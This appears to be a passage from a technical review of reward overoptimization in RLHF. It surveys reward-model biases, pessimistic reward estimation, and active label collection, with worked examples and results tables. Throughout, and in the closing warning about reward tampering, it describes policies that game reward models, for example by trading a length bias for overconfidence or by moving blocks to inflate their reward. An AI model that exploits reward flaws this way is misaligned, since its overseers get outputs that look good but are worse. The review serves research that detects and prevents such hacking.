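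Recent reward models still respond to surface features. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five strong reward models and found biases involving length, flattery of the user and overconfidence. They also found two less familiar biases, toward the styles of particular language models and toward answers in a particular position. *DynaCF* (2026) reports that reward models also respond to formatting and template-like phrases.

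Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, report how much such biases can matter on RM-Bench, a benchmark whose hard pairs set a plainly written correct answer against a more elaborate wrong one. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a widely used reward model, chose correctly in 89.0% of easy pairs but only 46.6% of hard ones, which is worse than guessing. Ye and colleagues trained a reward model whose scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery. It still got only 46.9% of the hard pairs right, so those three correlations can't be the whole problem. Nobody optimized a policy to produce these pairs, and many of them look like ordinary chatbot answers. The failures therefore suggest that the models learned a wrong rule inside the support of the preference data, more than that they extrapolated badly beyond it.

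Removing one bias can also lead the policy to exploit another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to optimize a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a newer Skywork reward model. In some runs, they subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the policy also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. They conclude that the policy switched from exploiting a bias toward length to exploiting a bias toward confidence. However, short answers leave less room for caveats, so the penalty may have raised expressed confidence even if the reward model didn't favor it.

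They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a correction that removes a bias from one that moves it elsewhere, even if the true reward of every response in the set is known. The difference appears only in responses that the new policy writes. They reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported the evidence needed to show that a bias had been removed rather than moved.

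To exploit a flaw in the reward, a policy must also be able to produce the behavior that the flaw rewards. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies rewards based on written rubrics instead of preference labels. In all but one of its training runs, the rate of the exploited behavior rose by at least 40% within about 100 steps of the first signs of exploitation. In the exception, the rewarded shortcut was a rigid format that the 4-billion-parameter policy had difficulty producing. A more capable policy might have exploited the same flaw quickly.

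### Evidence about the model class

None of these experiments directly compares the model classes. A direct test would fit a linear model, a tree, a Gaussian process and a neural network to the same comparisons, optimize each one with the same search, and measure the errors on labeled and visited states. Tien and colleagues come close by changing the network's size, and McKinney and colleagues by replacing one network with five, but both studies compare only neural networks. Each run by McKinney and colleagues also gathered its own labels, so the training data differed between runs.

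Kalra and Brown's CartPole experiment compares a tree with a neural network, and both failed when the cart started at the edge of the track. In the mini-golf study, the linear model and the Gaussian process were trained on different questions. Studies of explicit and implicit reward models use the same labels for both but mostly measure ranking accuracy.

Across experiments, exploits often match how the model class extrapolates. The spinning arm and the spoon behind the head exploited linear extrapolation, as theory predicts for networks of this kind. The gridworld agents pursued rewards that random starting weights had produced. Leaf 13 of the aircraft tree gave any distance beyond its threshold the reward of an excellent flight. These matches support the theory of how each class extrapolates, but they don't show which class is safest because the tasks, labels and optimizers all differ.

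A reward model's inputs can matter as much as its model class. In the feeding task, a linear model given the spoon's position relative to the mouth would have made the same mistake as the network, but one given only the spoon's distance from the mouth could have learned to reward stopping at the mouth.

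## Conservative reward learning

Pessimism means scoring each state by a low plausible value of its reward and optimizing that score instead of the best estimate. Worst-case planning in Lavaland and the minimum over an ensemble are two examples. Other pessimistic methods differ mainly in how they determine which values are plausible.

Let r(s) be the true reward of a state and L(s) a lower estimate that never exceeds it. If the optimizer picks the state ŝ with the highest L, then for every other state s,

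r(ŝ) ≥ L(ŝ) ≥ L(s).

The optimizer therefore loses at most r(s) − L(s) by not choosing s. This bound depends only on s, so it holds however badly the original reward model overrated other states. One good state with an accurate lower estimate is enough for a good result. But L must be a true lower bound at every state the optimizer can reach, including unlabeled ones.

### The penalty in a linear model

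Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, derive such an estimate for a linear reward, r(s) = w · φ(s). Let ŵ be the weights that fit the comparisons best, and let Δᵢ be the difference between the two items' features in comparison i. The matrix

Σ = Δ₁Δ₁ᵀ + Δ₂Δ₂ᵀ + … + ΔₙΔₙᵀ

is the one behind the Bayesian linear head's uncertainty, without the ridge term. With high probability, the true weights lie in the confidence set

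{w : √((w − ŵ)ᵀ Σ (w − ŵ)) ≤ c}.

This set is an ellipsoid around ŵ, narrow in directions that many comparisons test and wide in the others. The lowest reward that any weights in the set give to a state with features φ is

ŵ · φ − c√(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no weights in the set can lower the reward by more than the second term, and one point on the edge of the ellipsoid lowers it by exactly that much. Maximizing this score is called pessimistic maximum likelihood.

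Suppose judges have compared 100 pairs of items that differ by 1 in the first feature only, and one pair that differs by 1 in the second only. Then Σ = diag(100, 1). With c = 2, the penalty is 2 × √(1/100) = 0.2 for a state with features (1, 0) and 2 × √1 = 2.0 for one with (0, 1). Three more comparisons of the second kind would halve the penalty for (0, 1) to 1.0.

If a feature never varied within a pair, Σ has no inverse. Zhu and colleagues therefore add the same ridge term, λ, which makes the penalty for one unit of that feature c/√λ. With c = 2 and λ = 0.01, the penalty is 20 points, whereas an ordinary ridge penalty on the weights would subtract nothing.

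As in Lavaland, the penalty needs a reference point. Suppose two actions have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature cancels in every comparison, so the penalty on either action grows without limit as λ shrinks, even if judges have compared the two a thousand times. If the penalty is instead applied to each action's difference from (1, 0), the first feature cancels there too, and the penalty stays bounded. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

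### Where maximum likelihood fails

Maximum likelihood, the usual way of fitting rewards to the judges' choices, ignores how many comparisons support each reward. Zhu and colleagues construct a case where this leads to a bad choice no matter how much data there is. In a kitchen robot version of their case, a trip can be slow or fast and its cup empty or full. The true reward adds 0.1 for a fast trip and subtracts 1 for a full cup. Judges compare fast and slow trips 100 times, always with full cups, but compare full and empty cups only once, on slow trips. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the judge has a 27% chance of picking the full cup in that one comparison.

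If that happens, maximum likelihood raises the weight on a full cup as far as the model allows, which is about 1.4 with the paper's limits. Suppose the other comparisons give the correct weight on speed. With c = 2 and the slow, empty trip as the reference, the scores are:

| Trip | True reward | Maximum-likelihood score | Penalty | Pessimistic score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast, full | −0.9 | 1.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
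| Slow, full | −1.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 | −0.6 |
| Slow, empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast, empty | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

Maximum likelihood picks the fast trip with a full cup and loses 1 point relative to the best trip. More comparisons of speed don't help, and Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least 0.1 for any number of them. Pessimism picks the slow, empty trip, which loses only 0.1. With more than 400 comparisons of speed, the penalty on the fast, empty trip falls below 0.1, and pessimism picks that trip instead.

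Their general guarantee is that a policy chosen pessimistically does worse than the best policy by at most about twice the penalty on the best policy's average features. The coverage condition requires this penalty to stay bounded, which means that the comparisons must test the directions in which the best policy differs from the reference but don't need to cover bad policies. If the condition holds, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and in general no method can improve on that rate by more than a constant factor.

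The data can cover a state that appears in no comparison. Nobody judged the fast trip with an empty cup, but it differs from the reference only in speed, which 100 comparisons tested. This assumes the linear model is right. If speed mattered differently with an empty cup, we could not use those 100 comparisons to judge the unlabeled trip.

The theory's value of c also grows exponentially with the range of rewards the model allows, so engineers would have to tune it in practice. For nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues' error bound has an extra curvature term that doesn't shrink with more data, and removing it remains an open problem in their paper. Methods for neural networks therefore compute their penalties in other ways.

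### Training a reward model against its own optimizer

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model and fine-tune it to be pessimistic. Their method, PET, minimizes

(average reward of best-of-n responses − average reward of the reference policy's responses) + β × (loss on the comparisons).

At each step, PET samples 64 responses to a prompt, finds the one the current reward model scores highest, and lowers its reward relative to a response from the reference policy. The loss on the comparisons penalizes changes that contradict the labels, so high scores tend to fall unless the labels support them.

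If no comparison tests a feature and the feature is unrelated to the rest of the reward, this objective is lowest when the feature's weight is zero. A positive weight makes best-of-n favor responses that have the feature, a negative weight makes it favor responses that lack it, and either one widens the gap between best-of-n and the reference policy. PET therefore removes the incentive to seek the feature without discouraging it, whereas the linear penalty discourages it.

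The researchers trained 1-billion-parameter models to summarize Reddit posts, and a larger language model compared the results with human summaries. Best-of-64 sampling won 32.0% of the time with the ordinary reward model and 39.2% with the pessimistic one. They also used both models for reinforcement learning. These are the win rates, with the KL divergence from the reference policy in parentheses:

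| Reward model | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9 nats) | 7.2% (193 nats) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (12 nats) | 40.8% (114 nats) |

PET prevented the collapse that occurred with the ordinary model when there was no KL penalty. Its best result was only slightly better than the ordinary model's result with a KL penalty. The advantage was larger on a second task, writing positive movie reviews, where the policy trained on the pessimistic reward scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for ordinary training with a KL penalty and 95.0 for DPO.

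Xu and colleagues prove that best-of-n sampling with their pessimistic reward does about as well as any best-of-n policy that the data cover, provided that the model class contains the true reward. The proof doesn't extend to the policy at 114 nats. Best-of-64 sampling moves at most 3.2 nats from the policy it samples from, so PET never directly lowered the scores of most responses that reinforcement learning could reach. The good result at 114 nats therefore depends on how the network generalized.

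### Penalizing atypical responses

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) subtracts a penalty for unusual responses from the reward, without changing the reward model. The method trains a small network to predict the output of one of the reward model's layers on typical responses, which requires no preference labels. The small network should predict poorly on unfamiliar text, so its squared error serves as the penalty.

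They trained the predictor on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They then ran best-of-n sampling on new GSM8K problems, on the harder MATH-500 and on BigBench-Hard, which covers other kinds of reasoning. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512:

| Test | Reward model | Penalty alone | Reward model and penalty |
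| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two tests, choosing the most typical response and ignoring the reward model worked best. These results are good evidence for typicality as a selection rule, but weaker evidence that the penalty measures the reward model's error, since a penalty that measured that error should work best when combined with the reward.

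Accuracy at n = 512 reached 81.0% when the small network predicted reward-model features with the best setting, but never exceeded 74.9% when it predicted the output of a random network instead. A more accurate predictor tended to work slightly worse. Yu and colleagues explain that it predicts the features of unfamiliar responses too well, so its error no longer distinguishes them from familiar ones.

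Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use a penalty for reinforcement learning that looks much like the linear one. They compress each response into a small vector h, trained to keep what predicts preferences and discard the rest. The penalty is based on the Mahalanobis distance,

√((h − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − m)),

where m and S are the mean and covariance of h over the initial policy's responses. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that exploited the reward model were consistently outliers by this measure. Miao and colleagues also prove that the penalty is equivalent to a pessimistic objective in the compressed space.

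Zhu and colleagues' Σ is computed from differences within compared pairs, whereas S is computed from the variety of the policy's ordinary responses. If the policy often cites studies but no comparison depends on whether the studies exist, an invented citation can count as familiar under S. The compression may also discard the difference between real and invented citations, which would be another case of feature collapse. The predictor in Yu and colleagues' method can make the same error, because it also learns from the policy's own responses.

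### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction uses held-out examples to set the width of a model's intervals so that they contain the true value at a chosen rate, such as 90%. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) applies it to a reward model that predicts several quantiles of a response's rating. The held-out examples need numerical ratings, so comparisons alone aren't enough.

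The 90% guarantee is an average over responses. If 5% of responses are unusual, the intervals can miss the true reward of all of them and still reach 90% overall by covering 95% of the rest. The guarantee also assumes that new responses come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. An optimizer can break this assumption by making the unusual responses common. Pan and colleagues prove a stronger result about individual responses, but it requires the predicted quantiles to approach the true ones as the data grow, and it still assumes an unchanged distribution. They acknowledge that severe distribution shift during policy optimization may make their intervals unreliable.

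Their method uses the intervals in GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It multiplies each response's distance from the average by

V_signal / (V_signal + V_noise),

where V_signal estimates the real variation in reward within the group and V_noise comes from the width of the response's interval. If V_signal is 1 and V_noise is 4, the weight is 0.2.

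This reduces the influence of uncertain rewards in both directions, so it isn't strictly pessimistic. When an uncertain response scores below average, training also discourages it less. In the paper's example, a concise and useful answer scores 8, a padded one scores 20, and the group's average is 9. The new weight can nearly eliminate the push toward the padded answer, but training still discourages the useful one because the formula compares scores with the plain average.

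The experiments use fixed test sets and don't train a policy. On all three datasets, the method predicted ratings more accurately than every alternative for the half of the test examples with the narrowest intervals. On one dataset, it explained 79.4% of the variance in ratings, compared with 77.0% for the best alternative.

### Predicted variance

A reward model can also output a mean and a variance for each response, and the variance could be used as a penalty. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trains such a model on ordinary comparisons. Training tends to lower the variance on pairs that the model predicts correctly and raise it on pairs that it gets wrong, so the variance reflects where labels are noisy, not necessarily where they are missing. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* uses variance to represent disagreement among annotators,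 and its proof that the added anchor judgments determine the mean and variance applies only on the support of the data.

Penalizing variance would steer the policy away from jokes that divide judges, even when the labels determine the average opinion precisely. The model may also assign low variance to a kind of response that no judge has seen, because no label contradicts that estimate.

Sun and colleagues found that the raw standard deviation was a poor penalty. They instead measured how much a response's predicted reward distribution overlaps with those of other recent responses, on a scale from 0 to 1. In their tests, this overlap rose as the share of flipped labels approached 50%, then fell as the model learned the reversed preference. It was also higher on math, legal, Chinese and Japanese text than on ordinary chat, while an ensemble of five reward models gave similar uncertainties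 for all of them. In reinforcement learning, penalizing this overlap raised the peak win rate and delayed its decline.

The overlap can be misleadingly low when a reward is extremely high. For two responses whose rewards each have a standard deviation of 1, the overlap is 1 if their means are equal, 0.14 if the means differ by 4 points and 0.0003 if they differ by 8. A response that the model greatly overrates therefore overlaps with few others and gets almost no penalty. The results on unfamiliar languages and subjects don't test this case.

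### One formula for several penalties

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives several common penalties from a response's reward distribution. It imagines an adversary who can replace that distribution with a worse one but pays β times the KL divergence between the two. The lowest total that the adversary can reach is

−β log E[exp(−r/β)].

When β is very large, the penalty for changing the distribution is so high that the score equals the mean. As β approaches zero, the score approaches the lowest possible reward. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the score is exactly μ − σ²/(2β), which subtracts the same variance penalty that Coste and colleagues used, with λ = 1/(2β).

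In the earlier example, five ensemble members scored an odd response at 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all scored an ordinary one at 2.5. The odd response gets 2.8 with β = 10, which is above the ordinary response's 2.5, but only 2.2 with β = 1, which is below it. The normal approximation with β = 1 gives 0.5, lower than any member's score. The approximation can be far too pessimistic when β is small and the scores are skewed.

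The paper's Bayesian derivation gives the same formula with the signs reversed, so uncertainty raises the score, to μ + σ²/(2β) when the reward is normally distributed. The derivation gives a pessimistic score only after an adversary is added. An agent that maximized its expected reward would use only the mean.

Suppose that, in the single comparison of full and empty cups, the weight on fullness had a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. After a judge picks the full cup, the weight's expected value is about 0.4, so maximizing expected reward favors the full cup. That is a good bet if the prior is right. Pessimism gives up this expected gain to avoid the larger possible loss. This makes sense when a spill is worse than a missed opportunity, or when people expect most unfamiliar changes to be harmful, though they could put that belief directly into the prior.

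The paper is purely theoretical, and it states that the formula is reliable only if the distribution it starts from is reliable. If that distribution's variance doesn't track uncertainty from missing data, the formula will penalize the wrong responses.

### Why staying close to the reference policy is different

Pessimism should depend on how uncertain a response's reward is given the preference labels, but a KL or chi-squared penalty uses the response's likelihood under the reference policy instead. That likelihood can be a poor measure of the uncertainty when the labeled responses come from other models, which is common in practice.

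In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) distinguish two types of reward hacking that can result from having few labels. In Type I, a bad response wins its few comparisons by chance and the policy learns to produce it. In Type II, a good response loses its few comparisons by chance and the policy stops producing it.

Suppose the reference policy gives responses A, B and C equal probability. Judges have compared A and B hundreds of times, with A usually winning, but they have compared C with A only once, and C won. Moving all the probability to C gives a KL divergence from the reference policy of log 3, or about 1.1 nats, the same as moving it all to A. The KL penalty therefore doesn't account for how much more preference data there is on A than on C.

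Rashidinejad and Tian prove that DPO and several variants can fail this way even when the best response has good coverage. In their example, with rewards between 0 and 1, the policy has at least a 10% chance of losing more than 0.15 in reward. The result also applies to a variant with a chi-squared penalty, if the penalty is weak enough. That variant has a guarantee against overoptimization when the labeled responses come from the reference policy, but in the example they don't.

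A penalty on divergence from the reference policy can also be too conservative. It discourages an excellent response that the reference policy rarely produces, even if judges have labeled that response many times and its reward is well known.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where engineers can't compute how likely the labeled responses were. For example, some public datasets include responses from proprietary models whose probabilities aren't public. The paper's method, PEPO, trains several policies with a pessimistic form of DPO, each on a separate part of the preference data. It then gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any of the policies gives it, after correcting for their different zero points. When the policies disagree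 about a prompt, generating an answer takes longer because the method rejects more candidates.

PEPO provably needs the data to cover only one good policy, whereas ordinary DPO may need coverage of every policy it could learn. The proof treats each response as a separate entry in a table, so it doesn't address how a network generalizes to unlabeled responses. In experiments, PEPO consistently improved on DPO with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and also did well at 34 billion.

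### Good responses that pessimism rejects

Pessimism can make Type II failures worse because it lowers the scores of all poorly covered responses, good and bad. We saw this in Breakout, where the lower bound ranked the best player last. Guarantees like that of Zhu and colleagues don't rule this out, since they only ensure a result close to the best policy that the data cover. If the initial policy already produces excellent responses that the labels barely cover, pessimistic training can leave it worse than it started.

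Rashidinejad and Tian prove that this can happen with DPO and its variants, including one that adds a term to raise the probability of the preferred responses. In their example, the initial policy is the best available, and training makes it worse by more than 0.1, again with a probability of at least 10%.

POWER-DL combines a pessimistic objective with labels that change during training. For a pair with few comparisons, the label moves toward the value at which the pair no longer affects the policy, so the policy roughly keeps its initial preference between the two responses. POWER-DL scored up to 13.0 percentage points higher than DPO on one chat benchmark and up to 11.5 on another, and it maintained or improved accuracy on math problems. This approach is sensible when the initial policy is good, but it can preserve that policy's mistakes.

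### What each method assumes about unlabeled states

Pessimism also fails if the set of plausible rewards leaves out the true one. For example, the linear model predicted a reward of 7.5 ± 0.3 for an explanation with 10 worked examples, but the true reward was −12.5. The model would still rank that explanation first after subtracting two standard deviations.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* explicitly assumes that the average size of the reward error stays below an increasing function of ensemble disagreement and annotator variance. Two networks that extrapolate with the same wrong slope violate this assumption, because their error grows without increasing their disagreement.

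The methods also differ on a feature that no comparison tests. Suppose half of the kitchen robot's ordinary trips carry a full cup, but judges have compared only trips with empty cups:

| Method | Assumption about unlabeled states | Treatment of a full cup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pessimistic maximum likelihood | The reward is linear in the features | Large penalty relative to an empty cup |
| PET | Without support from labels, they deserve no advantage over the reference policy's behavior | Weight near zero |
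| Atypicality or Mahalanobis penalty | Scores are reliable on the policy's typical behavior | Little or no penalty |
| Conformal intervals | They resemble the held-out labeled states | No guarantee that the interval is wide enough |
| Predicted variance | The network extrapolates the variance correctly | Depends on the network's extrapolation |
| Adversarial formula | The predicted distribution is accurate | Depends on that distribution |
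| PEPO | Policies trained on separate labels disagree where labels are scarce | Lower probability only if the policies disagree |
| POWER-DL | The initial policy is a good guide where labels are scarce | Roughly the initial policy's preference |

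## Collecting information about unlabeled states

A pessimistic optimizer avoids unlabeled states without finding out whether they are good. Engineers can also ask people about those states, and one well-chosen label can improve the optimizer's choice more than thousands of labels on familiar states. In the earlier example, judges had compared explanations with 0, 1 and 2 worked examples, and a least-squares line led the optimizer to choose 10, the worst option. Suppose the engineers learn that x = 10 has a reward of −12.5. The new line slopes downward, so the optimizer chooses x = 0, which has a reward of 0. With the piecewise-linear network, the tree or the Gaussian process, the optimizer gets a reward of 1.5, the best available. If the engineers had asked about x = 3 instead, the line would still have scored x = 10 highest.

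### Questions that can change the policy

The most uncertain state isn't always the best one to ask about. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that gathers food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. Two routes could be best. Both collect a cherry and miss a pear, but one also collects an apple and the other collects corn, so the person needs to rate only the apple and the corn.

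Suppose the rewards are independent, with a standard deviation of 3 for the cherry and 1 each for the apple and the corn. The cherry is the most uncertain, but it adds the same amount to both routes, so the difference between the routes has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. Rating the cherry exactly leaves that variance at 2, while rating the apple exactly lowers it to 1.

Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL) applies this idea to any set of policies. A policy's return, G, is the sum of the states' rewards, each multiplied by how often the policy is expected to visit that state. The method repeats four steps:

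1. **Propose policies.** Sample several reward functions from the posterior and train a policy on each.
2. **Pick two of them.** Choose the pair π₁ and π₂ with the highest entropy H(G(π₁) − G(π₂)), meaning the pair whose difference in return is most uncertain.
3. **Pick a question.** Choose the question q with the highest information gain I(G(π₁) − G(π₂); answer to q).
4. **Update** the posterior with the answer.

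Finally, engineers train a policy on the average reward function. The method targets the difference in return between policies because picking the worse of two with nearly equal returns does little harm.

If the reward model is a Gaussian process and each answer is a weighted sum of rewards plus normal noise, steps 2 and 3 have exact solutions. Step 2 picks the pair whose return difference has the largest variance, and step 3 picks the question that would reduce that variance the most. For neural reward models, Lindner and colleagues apply the Laplace approximation to the last layer.

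They tested IDRL on two simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A simulated expert rated 20 clips. These are the average losses in true return relative to a policy trained on the true reward, so lower is better:

| Choice of questions | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the whole reward function | 13.3 | 17.2 |
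| IDRL | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, with policies proposed only once | 7.6 | 12 |

IDRL first chose clips near the starting point, where the early policies stayed, then chose clips farther along the corridor as the policies improved. The other methods spread their questions over the whole corridor. IDRL's reward model wasn't necessarily more accurate overall, but it led to much better policies. IDRL took about 40 hours of computing time per run, compared with 2 to 3 for the other methods.

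The results were more mixed on eight standard robot tasks with neural reward models and 1,400 simulated comparisons. IDRL learned faster on average but did worse than asking random questions on a few tasks, including HalfCheetah. Lindner and colleagues also caution that a reward model trained to find a good policy in one environment may not generalize well to others.

### Labeling hypothetical behavior

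With recorded behavior, a car has to leave the road before anyone can label a clip of it doing so. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* introduced ReQueST, which synthesizes the behavior instead:

1. **Model the environment.** Engineers train a generative model on recorded behavior. It predicts the result of each action and estimates p(τ), the probability of a trajectory τ.
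2. **Synthesize trajectories.** The method searches for trajectories that maximize J(τ) + λ log p(τ). A larger λ makes them more realistic. J measures one of four things: ensemble disagreement, high predicted reward, low predicted reward, or distance from the labeled data.
3. **Collect labels.** A person marks each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the engineers retrain the reward model. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the person is satisfied with the reward model.
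4. **Act.** Only then does a planner use the reward model in the real environment.

Searching for states with high predicted reward optimizes against the reward model, so people can see and correct an exploit before a deployed agent acts on it.

In one experiment with simulated users, an agent had to navigate to a goal region and avoid a trap. The agent started far from the trap in training but close to it in the test. The first demonstrations moved up and to the right into the goal, and the reward model extrapolated from them, predicting high reward for continuing in that direction past the goal. The first trajectories with high predicted reward went past the goal, and the user labeled them neutral. Later ones clustered inside the goal.

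ReQueST's reward model detected every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. With ordinary labeling, which used only behavior from the training environment, the reward model detected no unsafe states and the agent failed 75% of the time. But when the agent started from the same place in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than ordinary labeling, and sometimes did worse.

Leaving out the high-reward trajectories didn't reduce the reward model's accuracy in this task, perhaps because the search for unfamiliar states also reached the corners of the map. Accuracy did fall without the trajectories on which the ensemble disagreed.

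*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* replaced the simulated users with people. To provide data for the generative model, twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring a simulated arena with three apples and a cliff edge. Labeling took another 10 hours. For each clip, a contractor drew a curve that rated every moment from −1 to 1. The first 500 clips showed random actions, and the next 200 showed behavior optimized for high or low predicted reward.

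The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. A standard reinforcement learning agent, trained on the true reward, ate all three but fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning. ReQueST's training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them mistakes by the contractors as they explored.

The labels did not capture the whole task, because contractors rated how close the agent was to an apple. The best policy under those ratings would have been to walk up to an apple and stand there, so the researchers had to add a hand-written bonus for eating it.

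### Repairing a hand-written reward

Engineers can often write a reward that is mostly right. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* keeps that proxy and learns a correction g from comparisons:

r̂ = r_proxy + g.

In each round, the researchers train a policy on the current reward, and a judge compares its trajectories with those of a reference policy. If the new policy exploits an overrated state, it tends to lose these comparisons.

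A preference for one trajectory over another can be explained by raising the reward of the preferred trajectory or by lowering that of the rejected one. The method favors the second explanation by penalizing the square of the correction on the preferred trajectory when the proxy ranks a pair wrongly. When the proxy ranks a pair correctly, training penalizes corrections on both trajectories.

The tomato-watering task, one of the four non-chatbot settings described earlier, shows why this matters. A sprinkler makes every tomato look watered, and the reference policy waters only three. Ordinary preference training raised the reward for those three tomatoes, so later policies went to them and neglected the others.

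The researchers tested the method in all four settings with a simulated judge, who made 361 to 6,241 comparisons per round. The repaired rewards produced policies better than the reference policy in every setting. After the first round of comparisons, no alternative did significantly better in any setting. One alternative chose the pairs on which an ensemble disagreed most. The researchers suspect that seeking uncertainty is inefficient in the glucose simulation, where many uncertain treatments are bad for the patient and labeling them reveals little about good ones.

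They also trained new policies on the repaired rewards, to check for the failure seen when new agents trained on frozen reward models. These policies were close to optimal in the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations. Training for longer than during the repair improved results in the pandemic simulation and did no harm in the traffic simulation, but performance in the glucose simulation eventually deteriorated.

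The repair can also stop too early. Once the policy beats the reference policy, the comparisons agree with the current reward and do little to correct it further. If the proxy underrates an even better option, the policy may never try it. The method also needs a reasonably informative proxy, and it failed in the tomato task when it started from a random one.

### Choosing comparisons for language models

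Evidence is mixed on whether choosing questions carefully helps language models. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* draws a reward function from the Laplace posterior and takes the response that scores highest under it. It then picks a rival, using a setting α to control the balance between the response whose chance of winning is most uncertain (α = 0) and another strong response (α = 1).

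With a 70-million-parameter model and 1,400 comparisons, the best setting, α = 0.5, reached an average accuracy of 59.7% over three runs, compared with 56.1% for random pairs. With 3,500 comparisons, α = 1 was best, at 63.5% compared with 54.9%, but these figures came from a single run. The labels came from another reward model, and the researchers didn't train a policy to see whether the more accurate reward model was harder to exploit.

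*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) trained policies with up to 7 billion parameters using DPO, and collected new labels on the current policy's responses throughout. Its selection rule picked prompts on which the policy was uncertain, then response pairs with a large difference in implicit reward. The rule gave no consistent advantage over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long.

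The rule did help when training was unstable. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, random selection sometimes made general ability collapse, and the rule largely prevented this. Oh and colleagues suggest that responses from the current policy are already informative, so a random sample is good enough. But they tested only one rule, and a large difference in implicit reward doesn't mean the answer could change the policy.

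Better uncertainty estimates may reduce the number of preference labels needed in robotics. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) updates a distribution over a neural reward model's parameters as each label arrives. On two sets of control benchmarks, this method needed fewer labels and gave better-calibrated predictions than other Bayesian methods for neural networks.

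### Linking new states through a description of intent

A description of what the person wants can sometimes replace new labels. In an example from *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026), a robot has watched a person pack a paintbrush and must decide whether to pack molding clay. A linear reward learned from the demonstrations does not assign clay a reliable value.

GIFT gives a language model the demonstrations and ordinary trajectories from the same scenes, and prompts it to infer the person's intent, such as "pack art supplies". The language model then classifies each new object by whether it serves that intent. The robot keeps the same reward function, but scores an object that serves the intent as though it were the paintbrush, and any other object as irrelevant.

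In four simulated tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, GIFT was more accurate than the alternatives at predicting which of two trajectories a person would prefer. It improved on the next best method by 20% on the two harder tasks and 7% on the two simpler ones. Methods based on appearance or wording made predictable mistakes, such as matching the paintbrush with a broomstick or a toothbrush.

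The intent is still an assumption about how labeled and unlabeled states are related. A demonstration with a paintbrush would also fit the intent "set aside painting supplies", in which case the clay should stay behind. A person can easily check a written intent, but GIFT doesn't ask for confirmation or abstain when the intent is uncertain. Amin and colleagues propose adding confirmation questions in future work.

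### Blind spots and new exploits

Methods that choose questions by uncertainty miss states where the reward model is confident but wrong. The Bayesian linear model described earlier predicted a reward of 7.5 ± 0.3 for an explanation with 10 worked examples. Practically every reward function sampled from its posterior has a positive slope, so every policy that IDRL proposes would choose x = 10. Because the policies don't differ, nothing would lead IDRL to ask about x = 10, the state that matters most. A search for high predicted reward would show people x = 10 immediately, because it doesn't depend on the uncertainty estimate. But it won't find good states whose reward the model underestimates, such as the pot of gold in Lavaland.

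Merker and colleagues found a similar problem when a robot's starting beliefs come from demonstrations. If the person gave little attention to one feature, the robot can start with a confident but wrong belief about it and waste its first questions correcting the error. The flat prior described earlier avoids this. In simulations where the robot could ask only a few questions, the prior improved on standard active learning by up to 30.8%. In their user study, the prior and the instruction about what to watch for each helped, and using both helped more.

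People may be unable to judge the states that matter. In a car-racing game, ReQueST's least realistic trajectories were hard to interpret, and the method worked best with the most realistic ones. In one arena of the 3D experiments, the distance between two blocks determined the reward signal, and a standard agent pushed the blocks apart to get a permanently high reward. Contractors could penalize this because the researchers had told them to give low ratings near the blocks. The researchers warn that future AI systems may tamper with their rewards in ways that people can't recognize.

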